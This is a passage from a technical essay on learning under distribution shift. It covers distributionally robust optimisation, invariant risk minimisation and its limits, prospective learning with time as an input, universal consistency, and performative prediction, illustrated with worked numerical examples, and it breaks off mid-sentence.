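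The adversary can choose from infinitely many distributions, but duality theorems reduce its problem to a much smaller one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) surveys these theorems. For the Kullback–Leibler ball, the largest risk is the minimum of $\lambda r + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ over a single number $\lambda > 0$.

A *Wasserstein ball* lets the adversary move data points, even to places where there was no data. The simplest Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If every message's score is at least 0.1 from a filter's threshold, an adversary limited to a distance of 0.01 can push at most 10% of messages across it, or 2% if every score is at least 0.5 away. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares Wasserstein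 balls with divergence balls in a problem with uncertain demand. The worst distribution in the divergence ball had gaps in it, while the one in the Wasserstein ball looked more realistic.

When the data come from known groups, such as hospitals, $\mathcal{M}$ can contain all mixtures of them. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst single group. *Group DRO* therefore minimises the risk of the worst-off group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this suits a future that resembles a mixture of the observed groups, but that estimates from small groups are noisy. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and each supplies 30 data points, the highest observed rate will be about 19% on average. The learner may then prioritise a group whose observed rate is high only by chance.

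### How large should the set be?

A set that is too small leaves out the future that occurs. If the forecaster had considered only chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the robust forecast would have been 0.7, and its largest risk would have been 0.21. If the chance then turned out to be 0.3, the risk would be 0.37.

A set that is too large makes the robust forecast useless. A forecast of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 whatever the chance is, and it is the robust choice for any set with chances on both sides of 0.5. So even the set with 0.9 and 0.3 gives the same forecast as complete ignorance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes for Wasserstein balls. A radius of zero gives the sample average, and a large enough radius lets the adversary put all the probability on the worst outcome.

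Many users of DRO assume a single true distribution and choose the set to cover errors in estimating it. As Fröhlich and Williamson point out, knowing the true distribution would then make the set unnecessary. Under drift, the set must also cover future changes in the distribution, so even a learner who knew today's distribution exactly would need one.

When frequencies diverge, the distributions they keep returning to can serve as the set. Minimising the upper expectation of the loss is then DRO over that set. On the doubling-block sequence, the set contains every probability of a 1 from 1/3 to 2/3. The robust forecast is 1/2, which always has a squared loss of 0.25, while the average loss from always forecasting 0 repeatedly rises back to 2/3.

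Finance uses the same mathematics to summarise uncertain losses. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) describes how machine learning has borrowed *coherent risk functions* from finance, including *conditional value-at-risk*, the mean of the worst losses. Averaging the worst 10% of losses is equivalent to letting the adversary multiply any data point's weight by up to ten. For the two spam filters with a risk of 0.12, this average is 1.2 for the one that blocks legitimate mail and 1.0 for the other. The set $\mathcal{M}$ can therefore represent a dislike of large losses as well as a belief about possible futures.

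### Relationships that hold everywhere

Group DRO prepares a learner for futures that lie between the groups, but not for those beyond them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to tell whether the digit is 5 or more, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The pictures come from two training *environments* and one test environment, where an environment is a setting, such as a place or period, with its own distribution. A rule that uses only colour is wrong on 20% of pictures in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule that uses only the digit is wrong on 25% in both. If we choose the rule with the lower error in its worst training environment, we choose the colour rule, which is wrong on 90% of pictures in the test environment.

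Reweighting the training environments cannot prevent this, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that minimising the largest risk over environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their risks, as in the example with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The evidence against colour is that its relationship with the label differs between the environments while the digit's does not, and shuffling the data together destroys this evidence.

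The motive for looking for stable relationships is causal. In an example adapted from "Invariant Risk Minimization", let a cause $X_1$ have variance 10, let the outcome $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance 10, and let an effect $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear predictor from both inputs is $(X_1 + 10X_2)/11$, with a mean squared error of 0.91. Using $X_1$ alone gives an error of 10. If a fault then fixes $X_2$ at 0, the error of the two-input predictor rises to 18.3, and if the fault fixes $X_2$ at a million, it exceeds 800 billion, while the error of the causal predictor, which uses only $X_1$, stays at 10 in both cases.

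More generally, suppose that interventions may change anything except the expected outcome given its direct causes, as long as the noise stays bounded. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor then has the lowest worst-case risk if and only if it uses only the direct causes. An older method, invariant causal prediction, looks for such causes among the observed variables, but this makes little sense for pixels. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) instead learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input, together with a classifier $w$ that acts on it:

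$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ in every training environment } e.$$

This is hard to solve, so their practical version fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right].$$

The penalty is zero if slightly rescaling the predictor would not reduce the risk in any environment. In the causal example, the best multiple of $X_2$ alone is 0.952, and it becomes 0.976 if the two variances of 10 rise to 20, so no single multiple avoids the penalty in both environments. The best multiple of $X_1$ is 1 in both.

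On the coloured digits, this method got 67% of test pictures right, compared with 17% for ERM. But invariance is not always useful. In the earlier example of fitting lines to $y = x^2$, the two sets of inputs had different best slopes. The only line that satisfies the constraint in both environments predicts 0 everywhere, even though $x$ determines $y$ completely.

### Shortcuts that look invariant

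Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while the relationship between the label and $d_e$ "environmental" features varies. With unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, and inputs that are a linear function of the features, the solution to the ideal IRM problem is the best invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$, under mild conditions.

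To see how IRM fails, suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One invariant feature has mean $y$, and two environmental features have means $2y$ and $y$ in one training environment and $y$ and $2y$ in the other. Each feature has noise of variance 1. The relationship between each environmental feature and the label changes, but the sum of the two features has mean $3y$ in both environments. A predictor that uses the invariant feature and this sum satisfies IRM's constraint. It errs about 1% of the time, compared with 16% for the invariant feature alone, so IRM selects it. If the environmental means become $-2y$ and $-y$ in a new environment, this predictor errs 93% of the time. A third training environment with means of $y$ and $y$ would have ruled out this predictor, because the sum has mean $2y$ there.

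For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and every feature elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training point in 30 trillion, and IRM's penalty on it is negligible. In a sufficiently distant environment, it behaves almost exactly like ERM. If the environmental correlations are also reversed strongly enough, nearly all its predictions are wrong. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce such a predictor.

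Finite data add further problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that a predictor that is invariant in the population may not be invariant on a sample. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) warns that penalties based on training error may fail to rule out shortcuts. For example, a model that fits every training label perfectly has almost no gradient to penalise, even if it relies on a shortcut.

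Risk extrapolation, an alternative to IRM, penalises differences in risk between environments, so it can penalise the right predictor. In the causal example, predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other only because the noise differs.

### Conditions for success

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that solving the ideal IRM problem minimises the largest risk over all environments under four conditions, without assuming linear relationships. Three are fairly mild: the training data must cover all values of the stable features, the representation must have more dimensions than those features, and the label's distribution must vary continuously with them. The fourth, which is demanding, is that every relationship that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere. The sum in the example above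 violates this condition, so the theorem does not conflict with the earlier failures. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments would satisfy the fourth condition in their general setting.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In one version of their model, doubling the differences between environments cuts the data needed from each to a quarter, as does having four times as many environments. But the environments must differ in every direction that a shortcut could take. The two in the example do not, because nothing varies along the sum. $E$ environments provide at most $E - 1$ independent differences, so even diverse environments must still satisfy $E > d_e$.

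Even with suitable environments, the search may take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) observes that existing methods for general invariance rely on exhaustive search over subsets of variables, and 30 candidate variables have over a billion subsets. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments that exhaustive search can solve from a moderate amount of data. If a related problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can solve the problems they construct.

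*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) adds that any set of variables that includes the outcome's direct causes and excludes everything the outcome affects is also invariant. This is a problem for a scientist looking for causes but not for prediction, because all these sets give the same stable predictions.

The form of the penalty also matters. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) studies a model in which each feature's coefficient is the product of two parameters. With one plausible choice of the model's constants, a shortcut whose coefficient is 0.9 without any penalty is removed by a penalty of strength 9.9 on one of the parameters. A penalty of the same strength on the coefficient itself leaves 0.08, and no finite strength removes the shortcut. An equally predictive feature that is a tenth as sensitive to the environment keeps a coefficient of 0.67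 under the first penalty, so a range of strengths removes the shortcut and keeps the useful feature. Finding that range requires knowing how sensitive each feature is, which cannot be determined from a finite number of environments without further assumptions. If the penalty is too strict, the model may discard weak but useful invariant features, a problem that *DivIL* (2025) calls "over-invariance".

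When a distribution changes over time, past periods can serve as environments. However, if the distribution drifts slowly, neighbouring periods are nearly alike and provide little of the diversity these methods need. The data may also lack environment labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method that learns environment weights in such cases, assuming that the training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of distinct ones. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because the parts then have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one is looking for.

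## Can the change itself be learned?

Methods based on invariance keep the relationships that stay the same and discard those that change. But some changes follow a pattern, and a learner can use that pattern. A shop that has noticed that demand for Santa hats rises every December can order them in November, before any new sales data arrive.

### The alternating coin

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, consider a stream of independent coin tosses in which the chance of a 1 is 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. As with the two alternating coins in the second section, half the labels are 1s in the long run, so the error rates of "always 0" and "always 1" both converge to 50%. Predicting 0 at odd times and 1 at even times gives an error rate of 20%. ERM over the constant predictors has a stable target here, but a predictor that reaches it is no more accurate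 than random guessing.

The methods for gradual drift don't help either. Repeating the last label, which did well on the doubling-block sequence, errs on 68% of tosses because consecutive labels differ that often. A long window mixes the two kinds of toss almost equally. A learner with no static regret still errs half the time, and the chances change too fast for the bounds on dynamic regret to be useful.

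Yet the pattern is easy to find. Suppose the learner considers four sequences of predictions, two that always predict the same outcome and two that alternate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 114 tosses are enough to pick out the best of the four with 95% confidence. De Silva and colleagues also tried learners that knew less. One did not know that the two chances add up to 1, and another had to test for when the distribution changed. Both approached the 20% error rate, but more slowly.

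### Prospective risk

A *prospective* learner uses the data up to time $t$ to choose a whole sequence of predictors $\mathbf{f} = (f_1, f_2, \dots)$, one for each moment. Its long-run future loss is

$$\bar{\ell}_t(\mathbf{f}) = \limsup_{\tau \to \infty} \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau} \ell(f_s, z_s),$$

and its *prospective risk* $R_{>t}(\mathbf{f})$ is the expected value of this loss given the data so far. Like the upper expectation, the upper limit exists even if the average never settles.

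*Prospective ERM* chooses the sequence that has done best on the past:

$$\hat{\mathbf{f}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{H}_k} \; \max_{u_k \le m \le t} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \ell(f_s, z_s).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{H}_2 \subseteq \dots$ are growing classes of sequences, and $k$ increases with $t$ but may lag behind it. The maximum over $m$ estimates the upper limit from past data. In practice, De Silva and colleagues replace it with the ordinary average over all $t$ data points. Prospective ERM is then ordinary ERM with the time $s$ as an extra input alongside $x_s$.

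Their main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the classes eventually contain sequences about as good as any learner could choose. If $R^*_{>t}$ is the lowest prospective risk attainable with the same past data, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{H}_t} R_{>t}(\mathbf{f}) - R^*_{>t}\right] = 0.$$

The second is that past losses are a good guide to future ones, for all sequences in the class at once:

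$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{H}_t} \left|\,\bar{\ell}_t(\mathbf{f}) - \max_{u_t \le m \le t} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \ell(f_s, z_s)\right|\right] \le \gamma_t,$$

where $\gamma_t$ tends to zero and $u_t \le t$ grows without limit. If both conditions hold for every process in a finite family, the risk of prospective ERM comes arbitrarily close to $R^*_{>t}$, with probability as near to 1 as one likes, once $t$ is large enough.

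The theorem relies mainly on the second condition. This condition holds for the four sequences in the coin example, whose past and future averages converge on the same values. It fails if the class includes, for every possible history, a sequence that reproduces that history and then predicts 0 forever. One of these sequences always fits the past perfectly, like the spam filter that memorised its training messages. Nobody can verify the condition from past data, because it concerns future losses. The theorem therefore assumes that the past is a good guide to the future for time-dependent predictors, as the classical theory does for fixed ones.

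If the process repeats with a known period, prospective ERM splits into separate ERM problems, one for each position in the cycle. The amount of data needed then grows at most in proportion to the period. In the first section, estimating one filter's error rate took 738 messages, so estimating it separately for each day of the week would take 5,166. Estimating it separately for each day of the year would take 738 years at one message a day, so a learner would have to pool neighbouring days.

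De Silva and colleagues also prove that ERM without time as an input can fail to beat chance on data with inputs. In one example, the input is 1 or −1 and the two labels swap at every step, so every fixed predictor is wrong half the time. In a second example with three inputs, only the label of the middle one keeps swapping. Without noise, the best fixed predictor's error rates at odd and even times add up to 1/3, so it is wrong on a sixth of the data. This is better than chance, but a predictor that used the time would make no errors.

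### Experiments on predictable streams

De Silva and colleagues tested prospective ERM on three streams of this kind. In the simplest, the input is a positive or negative number, and its label alternates between its sign and the opposite sign every 20 steps. The other two streams use handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes. They cycle through four tasks of 10 steps each, which cover five, four, four and three classes. The same picture can need different labels in different tasks. For example, a picture from the fourth class has label 4 in the first task and label 1 in the second. Random guessing has an error rate of 0.5 on the first stream and 0.742 on the other two.

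Neural networks were trained on the first $t$ data points and tested on the rest of the stream, for many values of $t$. Prospective ERM, which takes time as an input, was compared with three baselines that do not: ERM on all past data, a network updated at each step using the last eight data points, and a method for learning a series of tasks without being told when the task changes. The error of prospective ERM fell to zero on the simple stream and close to the lowest attainable level on the two image streams. All three baselines did far worse. Prospective ERM also approached the best attainable risk when the order of the tasks was partly random, with one set of transition probabilities for 10 steps and another for the next 10.

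The test suits prospective ERM because it freezes every predictor at time $t$ and uses it for thousands of further steps, whereas methods that adapt to recent data normally keep updating. De Silva and colleagues also built the streams so that the changes would be predictable. They say they avoided the usual benchmarks for learning a series of tasks because the changes in those have no pattern to discover. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a pattern of change when there is one, but not how often real data have one. De Silva and colleagues say it remains to be seen in which real applications their method will do better.

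### How to represent time

The networks did not receive the time as a single number. They received 50 numbers,

$$\sin\frac{\pi t}{i} \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\frac{\pi t}{i} \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 25,$$

which are waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. All three streams repeat every 40 steps, so one of the waves had exactly the right period. When De Silva and colleagues instead used the slower waves of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, their networks performed poorly on the digits. The place where time enters the network mattered too. On the photographs, attaching the 50 numbers to the image instead of to a later layer raised the error rate by almost 20 percentage points.

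Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, tested a different kind of change, in which the inputs and the boundary between the classes move steadily in one direction. The waves did worse there than the powers $t, t^2, t^3, \ldots$, but did better on a periodic stream. This makes sense because waves repeat, while powers can continue a trend. The choice of representation is an assumption about how the world changes, and a learner that gets it wrong may find no pattern. They also found that a network that saw each data point only once needed about 2,500 points to learn the periodic stream, compared with 250 for a network that could store the data and train on them repeatedly.

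Later that year, *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an agent that looks for food on a track of seven cells. Food appears alternately at two cells, on a fixed schedule, and then dwindles. The best strategy is to leave one cell before its food runs out and reach the other just as new food appears. Standard trial-and-error learning methods found this strategy only when they had time as an input, and even then they needed far more steps than the new method. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this environment is very simple and that they have no guarantees for finite amounts of data.

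Time can be a useful input even when the labelling rule never changes. *Machine-Learning Emulation of Satellite Greenhouse Gas Retrievals* (2026) is about fast models that imitate a slower algorithm that processes satellite measurements. The algorithm is fixed and does not use the date, but its inputs drift, so the best simple approximation drifts too, as it did for the lines fitted to $y = x^2$. For linear predictors, the extra error in a later period is the squared difference between the old and new best coefficients, weighted by the mean square of the later inputs. The best slopes for those lines differed by 1.84 and the later inputs had a mean square of 12.5, which gives $1.84^2 \times 12.5 = 42.32$, the oracle drift found earlier. Adding the date can reduce this error because the class then includes predictors that change over time.

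### Changes without a timetable

Giving a learner the time does not help when changes follow no schedule. In another example from De Silva and colleagues, each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.1 and otherwise switches. In the distant future, both labels are equally likely, so the lowest long-run prospective risk is 1/2. But the next label can be predicted from the last one with an error rate of only 10%. For a prediction $k$ steps ahead, the lowest error rate is $(1 - 0.8^k)/2$, which is about 45% for ten steps. In experiments where a Markov chain like this one determined the task, a network with time as an input did about as well as ordinary ERM, even when the risk measure gave more weight to the near future.

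What matters in such cases is the *conditional risk*, the expected loss on the next data point given everything observed so far:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f, z_{t+1}) \mid z_1, \dots, z_t\right].$$

In this example, the conditional risk of predicting 0 is 0.1 after a 1 and 0.9 after a 0, although its unconditional risk is always 0.5.

Since the full history occurs only once, a learner can estimate the conditional risk only by treating similar histories as if they were the same. Zimin and Lampert proposed an estimator of this kind in 2015. Let $h_i$ be the stretch of data leading up to time $i$, for example the last five data points, and let $K$ be a function that is large when two stretches are similar. The estimate is the weighted average

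$$\frac{\sum_{i<t} K(h_i, h_t)\,\ell(f, z_{i+1})}{\sum_{i<t} K(h_i, h_t)}.$$

This method gives weight to data from similar situations, however old, whereas a window gives weight to recent data. It can also help a learner that does not know the time. On the alternating coin, such a learner can use recent labels to infer whether the time is odd or even. Its lowest possible error rate is 32% using only the last label, 26% using the last three, and 23% using the last five, compared with 20% for a learner that knows the time. But longer stretches recur less often. There are 32 possible stretches of five labels and 1,024 of ten, so a record of 1,000 labels would contain only about one example of each ten-label stretch.

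Mohri and Kuznetsov, whose doubts about stationarity and mixing came up in the first section, bound the conditional risk without either assumption. With weights $w_i$ on the past data, and up to logarithmic factors, their bound has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f, z_{t+1}) \mid z_1, \dots, z_t\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i\,\ell(f, z_i) + \operatorname{disc}(w) + C\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i^2}.$$

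The last term is the sampling error, where $C$ depends on the class of predictors and the confidence level. The middle term is the most by which any predictor in the class has a current conditional risk above the weighted average of its past conditional risks. Suppose the next toss of the alternating coin is even-numbered. "Always 0" then has a conditional risk of 0.8, and its past average with equal weights is 0.5, so this term is 0.3. Giving weight to just the even tosses makes the term zero and only halves the effective sample size.

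The middle term is hard to estimate because it depends on the next distribution. One way is to use the most recent data in place of the next point, which assumes that the distribution changes little in between. For the coin, this would be badly wrong. The last 100 tosses contain the same mixture as the whole history, so the estimate for equal weights would be close to zero. Hanneke and Yang also point out that estimating such a term from data requires significant further restrictions on the process.

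Their own result avoids this estimate but applies to unconditional risk. They assume that the total drift over $T$ steps is at most of order $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$, and that the dependence between data points $k$ steps apart fades at least as fast as $k^{-r}$. ERM on a suitable window, using only every so many data points, then has a total excess risk of order

$$T^{\frac{3 + (2+\alpha)r}{3+3r}}.$$

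This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average excess risk tends to zero even if the distributions do not converge. If $\alpha = 1/2$ and the dependence fades very quickly, the average over a million steps is about 0.1, ignoring constants. With $r = 1$, it is about 0.3. For the alternating coin, drift is proportional to time, so $\alpha = 1$ and the theorem does not apply.

A learner may also know what changes are coming without knowing when. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) measures what this uncertainty costs in a problem where the learner has to estimate a mean that occasionally jumps. The learner knows every value the mean will take, the order of the values, and that one jump will occur in each block of $H$ steps. Only the exact time of each jump is unknown. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the values are at least $\Delta$ apart, and there are $S$ jumps, then under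 suitable conditions the total error of any method can be at least of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta}\,S \log H.$$

After a jump, the estimate is off by about $\Delta$ until the learner detects the change. Detecting it without raising false alarms in the rest of the block takes around $(\sigma^2/\Delta^2)\log H$ steps. With $\sigma = \Delta = 1$ and 100 jumps in a million steps, the total error is about 920, ignoring constants. A learner with the full timetable would have no error.

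### Which processes can be learned?

De Silva and colleagues leave open which processes their approach can learn in general. This was already the main research question of *Prospective Learning* (2022), an earlier statement of the framework. In 2021, Hanneke answered a related question: if a fixed but unknown function determines the label of each input, what must be true of the sequence of inputs for a learner's average loss to tend to zero whatever the function is? A method that achieves this is called *universally consistent*.

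Hanneke (2022), in *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses*, restates the condition. Take any sequence of regions $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$ of the input space that shrinks to nothing, so that no input belongs to all of them. Then the long-run share of inputs that fall in $A_k$ must also shrink to zero on average:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_t \in A_k]\right] = 0.$$

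Suppose a spam filter sees only the sender of each message, and let $A_k$ be the set of all senders except the first $k$ to write. If a thousand people send all the mail, no message comes from $A_{1000}$ and the condition holds. If 30% of messages always come from someone who has never written before, the share of messages from $A_k$ is at least 30% for every $k$, and the condition fails. If the senders' labels are unrelated, every learner would mislabel half of the messages from new senders, or 15% of all mail.

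The condition is quite weak. It holds for every stationary process, for every process whose frequencies converge, and whenever there are only finitely many possible inputs, however irregular their order. It is necessary and sufficient for a learner that sees labels only for an initial stretch and must then predict without more. For an online learner, which sees every label after predicting it, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the first sender writes one message, the second writes two, the third three, and none of them ever returns. The condition fails because, for every $k$, the share of mail from senders after the first $k$ approaches 1. Yet a filter that stores the current sender's label errs at most once per sender, or about 1,400 times in a million messages.

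In the 2021 result, the label depends only on the current input, apart from independent noise. The 2022 paper allows arbitrary labels, which can depend on everything that happened before, as long as the inputs satisfy the same condition. The guarantee is then about regret, as in online learning. For every fixed function from inputs to labels, the learner's average loss eventually exceeds the function's by no more than an arbitrarily small amount. Stationary inputs are therefore enough, without the ergodicity that earlier theorems of this kind required.

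The method uses an infinite list of functions that can approximate any other function. It divides time into stages. Stage $j$ lasts $j$ rounds, during which the method follows the first $j$ functions on the list, choosing among them with probabilities that fall exponentially with their past losses. After $n$ rounds, its total loss exceeds that of the best of the first $n^{1/4}$ functions by at most $19\,n^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln n}$, plus a random amount that stops growing. For a million rounds, this bound is more than two million, which is too large to be informative. The bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about a trillion rounds, and even then the comparison covers only the first 1,000 functions. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but the algorithm is impractical.

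In 2022, Blanchard had just proposed a single online method that succeeds on every input sequence where any method can, provided that a fixed function determines the labels. Hanneke then posed the open question of whether one method could do the same for arbitrary labels.

### What has to persist

How well a universally consistent method predicts depends on what counts as an input. The alternating coin has no input, so the only fixed functions are constants, and the guarantee allows an error rate of 50%. If the input is whether the time is odd or even, one fixed function is wrong on only 20% of tosses, and the learner eventually matches it. Supplying the exact time violates the condition, even though any pattern over time is a function of it, because every input is then new. If $A_k$ contains all times after $k$, these regions shrink to nothing as $k$ grows, yet in the long run all the data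 fall in each of them.

The waves that De Silva and colleagues used satisfy this condition because together they take only finitely many values, but all 50 numbers return to the same combination only after about 53 billion steps. Their networks learned from far less data because they could rely on the few waves that mattered, whereas a universal guarantee does not assume that only a few matter. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues made the inputs move steadily in one direction, old inputs never came back. A network given powers of $t$ could still learn, because the boundary between the classes followed a trend that such a network can easily represent. Learning was possible there because the possible functions were restricted, whereas Hanneke's theorem relies on recurring inputs.

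No learner can predict well on every process, even when a fixed function determines the labels. Suppose the date is the only input, and each date's label was set in advance by a fair coin toss. The function from dates to labels never changes, but past labels contain no information about future ones, so every learner errs half the time on average, however much data it has. Any condition that makes learning possible must therefore rule out this process by requiring that something seen in the past will apply again.

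## What happens when the learner causes the change?

In the first section, spammers changed their wording after 9,000 messages. The filter is a likely reason, since senders whose messages stop arriving will try something else. Replacing filter A with filter B might prompt another change, so B's error rate on new mail might not stay at the 8% measured on past mail. By contrast, demand for Santa hats would rise in December whatever the shop predicted.

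A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank charges applicants more interest if its model rates them as risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic forecast can instead be self-negating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it.

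*Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner with the same title, reports that Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that published economic forecasts must fail because they change the economy. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 cannot be above the outcome and a forecast of 1 cannot be below it, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1.

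*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and in a computationally efficient way, no matter how the predictions influence the data. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast default rate of 5% might lead to interest rates at which 5% of borrowers default, and a forecast of 20% to rates at which 20% default. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second does far more harm.

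### A risk that depends on the model twice

Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution of the data once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use and people have responded to it. The *performative risk* of the model is its risk under this distribution:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = R_{P_\theta}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\theta}\left[\ell(\theta, z)\right].$$

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. Either factor of the distribution can change. Applicants may rearrange their finances to look safer, which changes the inputs, while higher interest rates change the labelling rule. The basic theory assumes that only the parameters affect the distribution, so the same model always leads to the same $P_\theta$.

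A model $\theta_S$ is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest risk on the data that result from its own use:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta R_{P_{\theta_S}}(\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on new data leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises $\text{PR}(\theta)$, meaning that no other model would have a lower risk once people had responded to that model. A learner can check stability using current data alone, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

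### When does retraining settle down?

Suppose the model predicts a single number $\theta$, the loss is squared error, and the outcome has mean $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ and a fixed variance. The best prediction for the current data is their mean, so each round of retraining replaces $\theta$ with $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at 0 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the stable point of 2. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without limit. A stable point still exists at −5, but retraining moves away from it.

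Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for convergence. It uses three constants.

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. The Wasserstein distance between $P_\theta$ and $P_\phi$ (how far probability must move on average) is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta - \phi\|$.
- The *smoothness* constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as a data point or the parameters move.
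- The *strong convexity* constant $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss in the parameters.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start. For squared error in the example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

To see why, let $G(\theta)$ be the best model for $P_\theta$. The expected gradient at $G(\theta)$ is zero under $P_\theta$. If the data change from $P_\theta$ to $P_\phi$, the gradient at that point can change by at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta - \phi\|$. Strong convexity means that the gradient grows by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the new minimum cannot be far away:

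$$\|G(\theta) - G(\phi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \phi\|.$$

Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two models by a fixed factor, so repeated retraining converges to a single point. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each round halves the model's distance from 2.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the three assumptions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. Drivers behave this way if they avoid a road whenever it is forecast to be busy. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, with a squared loss of 1 each time, and no stable point exists. Always predicting 1/2 would give a squared loss of 0.25.

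Finite samples make convergence harder to guarantee. The proof requires $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^m$ data points per round, ignoring constants and logarithms, to get within $\delta$ of the stable point, where $m$ is the dimension of the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.2$ and ten dimensions, that is ten billion points per round. This is a worst case, and problems with more structure may need far fewer.

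### Models trained on their own output

The same loop arises when a model's output enters its successor's training data. Suppose a share $s$ of the data comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed real source with mean $\mu$. If the model's output has mean $\theta$, the training data have mean $(1-s)\mu + s\theta$, so the sensitivity is $s$. Retraining pulls the model back towards $\mu$ if $s$ is below 1, but at $s = 1$ there is no such pull and sampling errors accumulate.

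Data can also lose variety when each model learns from the previous model's output. If each generation fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood to 100 draws from the previous one, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. If half the data in every generation are real, the variance settles within about 2% of the true value. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe *model collapse*, in which a model no longer captures important parts of the original distribution, as a hypothetical worry about language models. They also cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining generative models converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

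### Stability is not optimality

In the first example, the stable point is also optimal. Now suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and that the variance of the outcome is $1 + \theta^2/4$, perhaps because a higher price forecast attracts speculators. Retraining still settles at 2, because the best prediction is still the mean. But the performative risk is now

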